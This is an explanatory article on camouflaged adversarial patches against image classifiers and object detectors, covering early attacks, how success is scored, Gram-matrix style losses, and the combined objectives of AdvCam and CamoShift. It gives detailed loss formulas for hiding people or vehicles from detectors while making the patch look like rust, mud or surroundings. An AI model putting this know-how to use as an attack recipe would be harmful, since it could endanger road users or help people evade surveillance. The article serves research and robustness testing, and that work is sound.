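# Camouflaged adversarial patches: how natural styling trades against attack strength

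## What is a camouflaged adversarial patch, and why disguise one?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of a scene, that is optimised to cause a vision model to make mistakes. Researchers have used such patches to make an image classifier identify a banana as a toaster, and to make a surveillance detector miss a person in plain view. Most early patches were easy to notice. A camouflaged adversarial patch is also optimised to look like something ordinary, such as rust, mud, bark or a logo. The disguise usually makes the patch less effective, because a pattern that can use any colour has more ways to disrupt a model than one that has to look like rust.

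### Why small changes rarely survive a camera

Adversarial patches developed from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this to the largely linear behaviour of networks, so thousands of tiny pixel changes that each push the output the same way add up to a large effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023).

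The survey gives the standard formulation. For an image x and a model f, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that alters the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The subscript p sets how the size of the change is measured. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under an L∞ limit of 8, every pixel can change by up to about 3% of the range. An attacker who feeds image files directly into a model can succeed within such a limit, and a person comparing the original and altered files will see no difference.

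The attacker's knowledge matters too. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack the attacker lacks them, and either queries the model repeatedly or builds the attack on some other model and hopes that it transfers. (Guesmi and colleagues file transfer attacks under "grey-box", a label that other papers use differently.)

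Photographing an adversarial image can undo the attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone in normal indoor light, and counted how many the classifier then labelled correctly. Subtler changes were more likely to fail in this test. With a crude one-step attack, printing and photographing undid 12.5% of the successes at an L∞ limit of 16 and 61.1% at a limit of 2. A subtler iterative attack, aimed at the class the model considered least likely, lost 72.2% at a limit of 16 and 90.3% at a limit of 4. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) notes that there are physical limits on how imperceptible a perturbation can be, and that these depend on the sensor.

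Those limits are less strict than the early work suggests. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) included a real printer and camera in the optimisation, so that each step corrected for what the previous photograph had lost. Their classifier got five of six unaltered printouts right, three after an ordinary digital attack with an L∞ limit of 4, and none after their own attack at the same limit. The experiment used only six images and one printer, and Xu and colleagues leave robustness to changing conditions for later work. Still, the result shows that the small changes a camera destroys are mostly those that weren't designed to survive being photographed.

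Attackers usually prepare for changing viewing conditions with expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. At every step, the optimiser draws random rotations, sizes, lightings and noise, and improves the attack's average result over all of them. Athalye and colleagues used this method to print a three-dimensional turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. They also observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. An attack that must work on a moving camera therefore tends to become visible, and keeping δ small then no longer helps to hide it.

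### Patches, masks and detectors

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, drew the obvious conclusion and gave up on small changes. They let the attack replace part of the image outright. In the notation now common, a mask M holds a 1 at every pixel the patch p covers and a 0 everywhere else, and the attacked image is

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the scene stays as it was; inside, only the patch remains. Brown and colleagues trained the patch by expectation over transformation, with random positions and random background images thrown in, so that one patch would work in scenes its makers had never photographed. A photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table, which the classifier had called "banana" with 97% confidence, became "toaster" with 99% confidence once their printed sticker lay beside the fruit.

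A classifier of this kind returns one label for a whole picture. Most later work on patches attacks object detectors, which return a list of boxes. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes the output of YOLOv2, a widely used detector at the time. The network divides the image into a coarse grid and makes five predictions per cell. Each prediction has a box (position, width and height), an objectness score for how likely the box is to contain any object, and a class score for each kind of object. The confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the best class score. The software then discards boxes below a confidence threshold and, where several boxes overlap heavily, keeps only the most confident.

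An attacker can hide a person from a detector by lowering either the class score or the objectness score. Thys and colleagues tried both, with a patch about 40 cm square held in front of the body. They used the detector's own output on clean images as the answer key, so at their chosen working point it found every person in those images by construction. The detector found 87.14% of people with a patch of random noise, 77.58% with a patch optimised against the class score, and 26.46% with one optimised against objectness. The noise patch served as a control, showing that covering part of the body accounts for about 13 points of the loss. The patches transferred badly to Faster R-CNN, which has a different architecture.

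### How researchers score an attack

Average precision (AP) is the standard score for a detector, and the most common measure of a patch's strength is how much it lowers AP. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object enough, usually with an intersection-over-union (shared area divided by combined area) above 0.5. In an invented example, four photographs each show one person, and the detector also mistakes a lamp post for a person.

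| Box | Confidence, clean | Confidence, with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person B | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Lamp post (false alarm) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Person C | 0.70 | 0.40, box covers head and shoulders only |
| Person D | 0.60 | no box |

Henderson and Ferrari (2016) set out the calculation in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*. It goes down the list from the most confident box, recording at each step recall, the share of the four people found so far, and precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct. In the clean column, precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5 as recall reaches 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 1. By convention, each precision takes the highest value at that recall or any higher one, so the 3/4 becomes 4/5. AP is the area under the resulting curve, which is ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.90. With the patch, only A and B count as found,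 at precisions of 1 and 2/3, and AP drops to ¼ × (1 + 0.67) = 0.42. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes.

Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack achieves its goal, but papers compute it in incompatible ways. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the common formula, one minus the share of real objects correctly detected, which here is 1 − 2/4 = 50%. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the relative fall in the tester's chosen metric. With AP, that is 1 − 0.42/0.90, or about 54%.

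Cao and colleagues object that both AP and the common success rate overstate the attack's success. Person C still has a box, and a car would brake for it even though the box is too small. They count a person as hidden only when no box touches that person at all, and an image as a success when it contains at least one such person. By that standard the example scores 25%. Their own patches reached up to 52% on detectors they had not trained against, so the threat remains under the stricter count. Success is defined differently for patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there. The defence paper *DisPatch* (2025) follows a benchmark that requires only one false box with confidence above 0.3 that overlaps the patch even slightly.

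A success rate also depends on the viewpoints used to measure it. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, placed fixed patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and found that success at the original viewpoint often dropped sharply outside a narrow range of angles and distances. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests more broadly because many report only impressions, or success rates over video frames that do not allow a fair comparison between patches.

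### From obtrusive patches to styled ones

The idea of disguising adversarial patches is nearly as old as the patches themselves. In 2017 Eykholt and colleagues shaped their mask so that black and white stickers on a stop sign resembled graffiti, which people expect and ignore. In video filmed from a moving car, a classifier read the sign as the attackers intended in 84.8% of frames. Later that year Brown and colleagues made a patch resemble a tie-dye pattern, cut it to the shape of a peace sign, and found that it kept much of its attack strength. In 2019 Thys and colleagues did not try to disguise their patch, requiring only that its colours be printable and its colour transitions smooth.

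These early disguises lacked control over texture. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, added it with style transfer, which repaints one image with the colours and textures of another. Their method, AdvCam, lets the attacker choose the style and the region it covers, and examples include stop signs that appear stained, snowy or discoloured. Duan and colleagues already acknowledged a trade-off between stealth and attack strength. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic signs, calls the trade-off inherent but also credits patches from image generators with balancing the two, and whether both claims can be true depends on what "natural" means.

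### What "natural" means, and to whom

In some of this work, a natural patch resembles wear or dirt on the object itself, like the stains on AdvCam's signs. Other patches imitate a harmless item that somebody might have put there. Duan and colleagues made one that looks like a product label, and *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) traces a line of patches that look like QR codes, meant to arouse less suspicion. A patch can also be easy to see, as long as it looks as though it belongs. In simulated street scenes, Xu and colleagues changed the pixels of a mural by at most 8 steps in 255, which cut a detector's AP from 43.29% to 4.22%.

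Other camouflage aims to match the surroundings so that people overlook the object altogether. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which recolours whole vehicles, distinguishes two ways of doing this. One copies the pixels immediately around the vehicle, which works for a still picture, but a moving car would need repainting whenever its surroundings changed. The other borrows the look of something typical of the scene, such as blue sky for an aeroplane. A convincing logo would fail by this standard because it would still be noticed, so a good rating for naturalness in one sense is little evidence of naturalness in another.

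Duan and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both define stealth in terms of human observers, but software looks for patches too, and it may use different cues. Xu and colleagues point out that the strange textures of early physical attacks prompted a family of defences that search for abnormal texture. Other detectors measure the entropy, or disorder, of image regions. Such detectors may still flag a patch that a pedestrian would mistake for rust, and they may miss an ugly one whose maker has studied how they work. Calling patches stealthy or conspicuous without saying to whom obscures this difference. *The Unseen Adversaries* counts patch attacks among the stealthiest known, whereas Fang and colleagues complain that patches are often conspicuous.

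### Why study disguised patches at all

A person who notices an odd sticker on a road sign can peel it off, so an attack that depends on staying in place has to escape people's notice as well as fool the model. But Brown and colleagues argued that many models run with no human checking each input, and that people who do see a patch may take it for art, which would make disguise optional. Disguise seems more necessary where, as Fang and colleagues stress, people and machines watch the same scene and decide together.

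Testing is a better reason to disguise a patch. Cars acquire rust, new paint and decals, and Fang and colleagues argue that a detector should withstand plausible changes like these as well as small pixel-level noise. Designing camouflaged patches is a way to search for the worst cases within that range, which a collection of photographs of dirty cars would probably miss. Not everyone in security thinks attacks on cameras deserve the attention. Xu and colleagues quote an organiser of the Black Hat conference as saying that industry has cared little because the problem does not affect most of it.

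Duan and colleagues also suggest a benign use. The same technique could keep deep learning systems from detecting private information in an image without making the image look defaced.

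## How can a loss function tell whether a patch looks like ordinary texture?

To make a patch look like rust, an optimiser needs a formula that scores how rust-like the patch is and shows how to change each pixel to improve the score. The score has to depend on the kind of pattern and ignore where each part of it lies, because even two photographs of real rust have flakes and stains in different places and would match poorly if compared pixel by pixel. AdvCam and several later attacks take such a score from neural style transfer.

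### Feature maps and the Gram matrix

Neural style transfer uses the internal signals of a convolutional neural network. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. A filter slides across the image, and at every position the network multiplies the values under the grid by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. This produces a feature map, or channel, which is a new image that is bright wherever the old one resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge or a reddish spot. The next layer's filters work on these maps, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling steps between some layers halve the width and height of the maps, so each deep filter covers a large part of the original image.

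Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned feature maps into a description of texture. They passed an image through VGG-19, an object-recognition network with 16 convolutional layers, and wrote the output of each layer as a matrix F, with one row per feature map and one column per position. From F they computed the Gram matrix:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

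The entry for features i and j is large when both are strong in the same places. In a photograph of rust, the entry for a feature that responds to orange and one that responds to grain would probably be large. The diagonal entries measure how strong each feature is on its own. Because the sum runs over every position k, shuffling the positions leaves the matrix unchanged.

The style loss is the distance between the Gram matrix G of the patch and the Gram matrix A of a reference texture. For a layer with n feature maps and m positions it is

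Eₗ = 1/(4n²m²) · Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

and the full loss is a weighted sum of Eₗ over the chosen layers. Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and changed its pixels step by step to lower this loss. For several natural textures they obtained a new sample that was almost indistinguishable from the original, although it was not a copy. Later papers vary the arithmetic. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) divides each Gram matrix by the number of positions, so that the two images can differ in size. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, add up absolute differences instead of squares. Their attack, CamoShift, targets detectors that combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one, and its reference textures include rust, dried mud and surface stains.

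Style transfer also has to preserve the subject of the picture it repaints. For this, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, added a content loss, which compares the features F of the new image with the features C of the original at the same positions:

content loss = ½ Σᵢₖ (Fᵢₖ − Cᵢₖ)²

A toy layer with two channels and four positions shows how differently the two losses behave. The distances in the table are sums of squares, without the constant factors.

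| Pattern | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Gram matrix | Squared style distance from A | Squared content distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | 0 | 4 |
| C | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | [[2, 2], [2, 2]] | 8 | 4 |

Pattern B is pattern A rearranged. In both, each feature appears twice and the two features never appear in the same place, so the Gram matrices are the same and the style distance is zero. In pattern C the two features always appear together, as if every orange spot were also grainy, and the style distance from A rises to 8. The content distance from A is 4 for both B and C, so it cannot be used to distinguish a harmless rearrangement from a change in the texture itself.

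A Gram matrix records which features occur together but not where. Many different images can share the same Gram matrix, so an attacker can search among them for one that also misleads a detector. A little information about position does survive, however. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a coloured box in the corner of one source image reappeared near the same corner of the synthesised texture. They traced this to VGG feature maps that respond only along the borders of an image, probably because the network pads its edges with zeros.

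### Matching a distribution of features

It was unclear at first why a table of products should capture style. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) explained this statistically in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*. They treat each position in a layer as one sample, which records how strongly every feature responds there, so a 14-by-14 feature map provides 196 samples. On this view, two textures look alike when their samples seem to come from the same distribution.

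Statisticians can test that with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a function k, the kernel, to score the similarity of any two samples. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. Li and colleagues expanded the square in the style loss and reordered the sums to add over features before positions. The result was the squared MMD, up to a constant, with the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)². For patterns A and C, the similarities add up to 8 within A, 16 within C and 8 between them, and 8 + 16 − 2 × 8 gives 8, the same as the distance between their Gram matrices.

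Under this interpretation, the Gram matrix is one of several ways to compare textures. Li and colleagues replaced the squared kernel with a linear one, which compares only the average strength of each feature, and also tried matching the mean and standard deviation of each channel. All the variants transferred style reasonably well, though in deep layers the linear kernel produced thick strokes and the squared kernel produced a finer grain.

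However, none of these losses guarantees that the feature distributions match. Suppose a single feature has strengths (1, 1, 1, 1) at four positions in one image and (2, 0, 0, 0) in another. The first might be an even tint and the second one intense spot, but the sum of squares is 4 for both, so their Gram matrices are the same. This example contradicts the statement by Luan, Paris and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Photo Style Transfer*, that the Gram matrix implicitly encodes the exact distribution of the network's responses. *In the light of feature distributions* (2021) points out that matching means and variances also leaves differences in higher-order moments, such as how lopsided the distribution is.

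### Shallow layers, deep layers and the choice of network

The scale of texture the loss captures depends on which layers it uses. When Gatys and colleagues matched only the first layer of VGG-19, they got little more than structured noise. Adding layers up to the fourth pooling step reproduced increasingly large structures, but layers beyond that brought no further improvement. For a rust patch, the shallow layers would mostly determine the colour and fine grain, and the deeper ones the size and shape of the flakes. Duan and colleagues define AdvCam's style loss over all convolutional layers, but in their experiments they used the same layers as Luan and colleagues, who took one from each of the network's five blocks.

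Few of the numbers in these matrices are necessary. Matching every layer up to the fourth pooling step means matching about 852,000 of them. Gatys and colleagues cut this to 177,000 by using one layer per scale, with hardly any loss of quality, and to about 10,000 by compressing the features first. Even matching just 1,024 numbers, the average strength of each feature in five layers, produced what they call interesting textures. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a loss that depends on 10,000 summary numbers leaves much of the image undetermined.

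The deepest Gram matrices also carry information about which object is in an image, as well as its texture. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the object in a photograph from the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer alone. Its top-five accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the full network. A style loss that uses these deep layers therefore restricts some of the same features that an attack on an object-recognition model would try to change.

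Nearly all of this work uses a VGG network, although newer networks recognise objects better. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) investigated why other networks do worse at style transfer. They focused on ResNet-50, whose residual connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. Removing those connections drastically improved the stylised images, and adding them to a network that closely resembled VGG ruined its results.

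Wang and colleagues think residual connections cause the problem by letting large values accumulate. A strong response in one layer passes on to the next unless the layers in between produce an equally large negative correction, and that correction tends to create new peaks in other channels. As a result, the deep Gram matrices have a few very large entries. Squaring exaggerates the largest differences, so the optimiser reproduces a few dominant patterns of the reference and neglects the rest. VGG's responses are much more even. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing the responses with a softmax function, which compresses the peaks, largely fixed the problem, and some newer networks then outperformed a standard VGG.

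Whether the network needs training is less settled. Gatys and colleagues got no usable textures from a VGG network with random weights and concluded that learned filters are crucial. A year later, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reported high-quality textures from a single layer of random filters, and Wang and colleagues found that a random VGG network transferred style about as well as a trained one. The tasks differ, since style transfer usually starts from a photograph and texture synthesis from noise. In practice, attackers use an existing trained VGG. Duan and colleagues note that any public network can serve as the feature extractor, so attackers can compute the camouflage part of the objective without access to the target model.

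### Preserving what lies under the patch

The style loss ignores position, so optimising it alone may cover a stop sign's lettering with evenly distributed rust. The content loss penalises this. Gatys and colleagues computed it in a fairly deep layer because reconstructions from deep layers preserve objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels. Reconstructions from shallow layers reproduce the picture almost perfectly, which leaves little room for a new style. They also warned that usually no image satisfies both losses perfectly.

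In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues used the content loss in an attack on networks that estimate distance from a single camera image. They initialised the patch as a copy of the surface it would cover, so the content loss started at zero and grew as the patch came to look less like that surface. Zhu and colleagues compared their patch with a crop of the vehicle that carries it.

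Duan and colleagues treat the loss as optional for a small area with no content to preserve, such as a blank stretch of wall. When they compared results with and without it, the loss helped keep a traffic sign recognisable but barely changed a table lamp.

A second way to protect the original surface came from photo editing. Luan and colleagues found that ordinary style transfer made photographs look painted, with straight edges turning wiggly. They added a photorealism term that allows colours to change but discourages shapes from moving. Within each small window, it favours outputs whose colours are an affine function of the input colours, meaning a weighted sum of the original red, green and blue plus a constant. The weights can differ from window to window. An edge in the original lies in the same place in all three colour channels, so no weighted sum of them can shift it. The term is

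photorealism loss = rᵀQr + gᵀQg + bᵀQb

where r, g and b are the output's colour channels written out as long columns, and Q is the Matting Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per pixel that depends only on the input image. The loss is small when an affine recolouring explains the output well.

Luan and colleagues set the weight on this term to 10,000, against 100 for the style loss. Distortions returned at much lower values, and the style was only half transferred at much higher ones. Participants in their user study rated the results as photorealistic, though less so than those of a simpler method that only remaps colours across the whole picture. *Photo style transfer with consistency losses* (2020) reports that the Matting Laplacian leaves undesirable artefacts of its own, and replaces it with a different content loss.

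Cheng and colleagues adopted the term unchanged for their patches. It suits a surface that already has some texture to recolour. On a clean white door, though, it works against the disguise by penalising rust, mud or any other pattern, because every window of pixels is a single colour and any affine function of a single colour is also a single colour.

Luan and colleagues also addressed a problem they call spillover. A Gram matrix computed over a whole photograph doesn't record which object each feature came from, so a reference with many buildings can put building texture into the sky of the output. They labelled the regions of both images and computed a separate Gram matrix for each label, so that sky was matched with sky. AdvCam similarly uses a mask to confine its changes.

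### Smoothness and colour

Two simpler terms work directly on pixels. The smoothness loss, or total variation, adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

smoothness loss = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

In a single row of pixels with values 1, 0, 1, 0, the differences between neighbours add up to 3. For 1, 1, 0, 0 they add up to 1, so the loss favours broad areas of colour over pixel-sized speckle. Duan and colleagues found that the loss made only a slight difference to how their images looked, and that it helps little when the object and the reference are both smooth. They still recommend it for physical attacks, because earlier work found that smoother patterns hold up better when photographed. A drawback is that it also penalises the real grain in references such as rust or bark.

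Colour losses compare the average colour of the patch, and how widely its colours spread around that average, with the same two figures for a target. The idea predates neural networks: Luan and colleagues cite a method by Reinhard and others that recoloured photographs by matching means and standard deviations. In CamoShift the loss is

colour loss = |μ(patch) − μ(host)| + |σ(patch) − σ(host)|

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, and the host is the cropped image of the vehicle. On a plain panel the spread is close to zero, and the loss therefore discourages the high-contrast blocks typical of undisguised patches. It is as indifferent to position as the Gram matrix, because a panel that is half dark and half light has the same mean and spread as a fine chequerboard in the same two shades.

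CamoShift's loss terms compare the patch with two different targets. The style loss compares it with a photograph of rust or mud, while the content and colour losses compare it with the vehicle. Two further terms also compare it with the vehicle, using the automatic similarity scores SSIM, which is based on local pixel statistics, and LPIPS, which is based on network features. If the vehicle is white and the reference photograph is brown, some of these terms push the patch towards brown and others towards white. The optimiser produces a compromise that depends as much on the weights as on what any single loss measures.

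Fang and colleagues trained an image generator in two stages, first to restyle vehicles and then to fool a detector as well. In the second stage, the vehicles' colours drifted while the style loss hardly changed, so the optimiser could strengthen the attack by changing colours with almost no increase in the style loss. Fang and colleagues prevented this by adding a loss that compares the colours with those the generator produced after the first stage. They worked in LAB, a colour space that separates lightness (L) from hue and saturation (A and B), and compared only the A and B channels. They used the lightness channel in place of a content loss, requiring the restyled vehicle to keep the light and dark areas of the original. Without that requirement, the vehicles lost their shape. However, lightness also carries texture, so the requirement conflicted with the style loss, and Fang and colleagues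 acknowledge visible differences between some vehicles and their references.

### Substitutes for the Gram matrix

Fang and colleagues compare average features instead of Gram matrices. For each layer of a network, they average each feature over the vehicle and over the reference area, then add up the absolute differences between the two lists of averages. They explain that subtracting features position by position is not feasible because the vehicle and the reference area lie in different places and may come from different images. Averages avoid this problem, as Gram matrices do, and are much smaller.

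Averages also discard more than a Gram matrix does. In the toy patterns A, B and C, every channel has an average of ½, so a loss based on averages is zero for all three and does not detect the change from separate to coinciding features. But averages separate (1, 1, 1, 1) from (2, 0, 0, 0), which a Gram matrix cannot. Using several layers partly compensates for the weakness, since a deeper filter may respond specifically to orange grain, and its average then records that orange and grain occur together. This may be why Li and colleagues got comparable pictures from the linear kernel, which also compares averages. Fang and colleagues checked that their loss was better than no style loss. Without one, the generator gave all vehicles a similar and often unnatural look. They did not test their loss against a Gram loss.

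Their features come from a network that takes latents, which are compressed versions of images, as input. Stable Diffusion, the image generator they build on, does most of its work on latents, and decoding one into pixels for every loss computation is slow. *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024) avoids the decoding by training a VGG network to recognise objects directly from Stable Diffusion's latents and building a version of LPIPS on its features. The network was slightly less accurate than one trained on pixels, but its distances agreed with human judgements of similarity about as well, and computing the loss took 12 milliseconds instead of 117.

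LPIPS and its latent version compare features at matching positions, which makes them closer to a content loss than to a style loss. Fang and colleagues therefore use the full latent distance only for the background, which should not change. For the vehicle's style, they use the same network but average its features. The background term also helped the camouflage. When each vehicle had to match its own surroundings, the averages alone gave weak guidance, and reconstructing the background constrained the colours and lighting of the whole image.

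### What a low style loss leaves open

A style loss works poorly for ordinary surfaces whose appearance depends on how their parts are arranged. Gatys and colleagues report failures on very regular man-made structures such as brick walls. When they used a photograph that wasn't a texture, their method reproduced the local details but jumbled the layout. The same would happen to a logo or printed label unless a content loss kept its parts in place.

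Even for true textures, Gram matrices agree only partly with human perception. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 categories such as striped, blotchy and woven. They computed Gram matrices with 12 networks, used an algorithm to group the photographs by the distances between those matrices, and measured how much information the groups gave about the human categories. The best result was about 2.7 bits, compared with about 5.5 for perfect agreement. Deeper layers generally matched the human categories better, but networks that more closely resemble the primate visual system in recognising objects did not.

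This finding is weaker evidence against the style loss than it may seem, because categories like "blotchy" cover surfaces that look quite different from each other, and a patch only has to match one photograph. A near-perfect match may well look right. The finding matters more for the imperfect matches that an attack usually produces. Two patches with the same moderate style loss may look very different, one like slightly odd rust and the other like no familiar material.

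Relying on one photograph is limiting because real rust varies. *Gram-MMD* (2026) notes that most earlier uses of Gram matrices compare pairs of images. It proposes comparing two whole sets instead, by turning each image into a list of Gram entries and applying the MMD to the two collections of lists. This comes closer to measuring whether images look like real photographs in general, but it scores sets, and a patch designer usually has only one patch to judge.

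None of these losses measures whether the reference texture belongs on the object. A convincing patch of rust on a plastic bumper would have a style loss near zero. For their scene-level camouflage, Fang and colleagues used language models that can read images to help choose a typical element of each kind of scene as the reference. Cars in parking lots were made to look like trees, and boats on lakes like water. The style loss fell as each vehicle came to resemble its reference, regardless of whether people would expect a vehicle to look that way.

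## How are camouflage and attack combined in one optimisation?

Minimising only a style loss produces a patch that looks like rust, for example, but isn't adversarial. To make it adversarial, researchers add an attack loss, which falls as the target model performs worse, and change the patch step by step to lower the sum of the two losses. The form of the attack loss depends on the target model. Papers also differ in how they balance the attack loss against the camouflage and in how they define the weight λ.

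### AdvCam's objective

AdvCam, the 2020 attack on image classifiers, minimises

total loss = (style loss + content loss + smoothness loss) + λ × attack loss

The three terms in brackets provide the camouflage. Duan and colleagues held every other parameter constant and adjusted only λ, which here weights the attack. A larger λ favours fooling the classifier over looking natural.

The attack loss uses the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its classes. For an untargeted attack it is log p(true), the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which falls from about −0.03 to −4.6 as that probability drops from 97% to 1%. For a targeted attack it is

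attack loss = log p(true) − log p(target)

so the optimiser has to make the correct class less likely and the attacker's chosen class more likely. A classifier gets its probabilities by exponentiating a raw score for each class and dividing by the sum over all classes. That sum cancels in the formula above, and the targeted loss is simply the raw score of the true class minus the raw score of the target class. It can therefore be very low even when some third class has the highest score and the attack has failed.

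Neither version of the loss has a lower limit. Cutting the probability of the correct class from 1% to 0.1% lowers the untargeted loss as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, even though the classifier is probably already wrong at 1%. The optimiser can therefore keep worsening the patch's appearance to gain a margin that a digital attack doesn't need, though a printed one might benefit from it.

At each step, the optimiser computes the style and content losses with a public feature-extraction network and the attack loss with a classifier that the attacker can inspect. It updates the picture to lower their total, and a mask then restores every pixel outside the attack region to its original value. The attack region does not have to be on the object. Duan and colleagues altered only a price tag beside a revolver, and the classifier labelled the picture "toilet tissue".

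For physical attacks, the optimiser also places the altered object on random backgrounds and varies its rotation, size and colour. Expectation over transformation would average the attack loss over these views. AdvCam instead uses the view with the highest loss, where the attack works worst:

total loss = camouflage losses + max over views of (λ × attack loss)

Suppose the attack loss is 0.1 in two views and 0.9 in a third. The optimiser could lower the average, 0.37, by improving the two easy views, but it can lower the maximum, 0.9, only by improving the difficult one. The camouflage losses are outside the maximum, so the optimiser evaluates them only on the untransformed picture.

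Duan and colleagues started λ at 1,000 and raised it in steps of 1,000 until the attack succeeded or λ reached 10,000. In one experiment, they ran a targeted attack this way on each of 150 photographs, and 122 succeeded. They optimised on one VGG-19 classifier and tested on a separately trained one, which they call a grey-box setting. They left object detectors to future work.

### Attack losses for detectors

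A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for the same car. The attack loss must cover all of them, because if the attack suppresses only the most confident box, the software may report the next one.

Cai, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer*, built such a loss by reversing the one used to train the detector YOLOv3:

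attack loss = 0.05 × box loss + 1.0 × objectness loss + 0.5 × class loss

The objectness loss is the objectness score. The class loss uses inverted labels, so it is low when the detector assigns the wrong class. The box loss is the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, so lowering it moves the prediction off the vehicle. The three weights come from the YOLOv3 code, so they were chosen for training a good detector, not for hiding a car. Cao and colleagues objected that a car using the detector would still brake for a misplaced box, so the small weight on the box loss may be fortunate.

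CamoShift, the attack on combined visible and infrared detectors, uses a single product in place of separate objectness and class terms. Zhu and colleagues collect the set Q of predictions that the detector still makes around the target and average their confidence:

attack loss = (1/|Q|) · Σₖ sₖ pₖ

where sₖ is the objectness of box k and pₖ the probability of the target's true class. Either factor can bring the product down, so the optimiser can persuade the detector that a region is empty or that it contains something else.

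A loss that averages confidence over all boxes can score a failed attack as better than a successful one. Suppose ten boxes cover a car and the detector reports any box with confidence above 0.5. If nine boxes have a confidence of 0.02 and one has 0.92, the average is only 0.11, but the detector still finds the car. If all ten have a confidence of 0.2, the average rises to 0.2, but the detector misses the car. A loss based on the most confident box would rank these two cases correctly, but it would lower the confidence of only one box at each step.

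Minimising confidence also gives different gradients from AdvCam's logarithms as the attack progresses. Detectors usually compute objectness by passing a raw score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. Its slope at output s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when s is 0.01. Once the attack has suppressed a box, that box contributes almost nothing to the next update, and the camouflage terms dominate. The slope is equally small when s is 0.99, so the attack is slow at first to reduce the score of a very confident detection.

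The camouflage side of CamoShift, which Zhu and colleagues call the cost, has six terms:

cost = λ₁ style + λ₂ content + λ₃ colour + λ₄ smoothness + λ₅ (1 − SSIM) + λ₆ LPIPS

SSIM is 1 for identical images, hence the subtraction. The optimiser averages these terms and the attack loss over random transformations of the patch.

The patch must also work on the infrared camera. A trained adapter predicts how the visible colours will appear in infrared, and the optimiser pastes that prediction into the infrared image. CamoShift then moves the whole vehicle in that image by up to 1.5 detector grid cells in each direction and fills the gap with synthesised background. Three more attack terms reward low confidence at both positions, disagreement between the visible and infrared features, and a combined response with no clear peak. Another term penalises large shifts.

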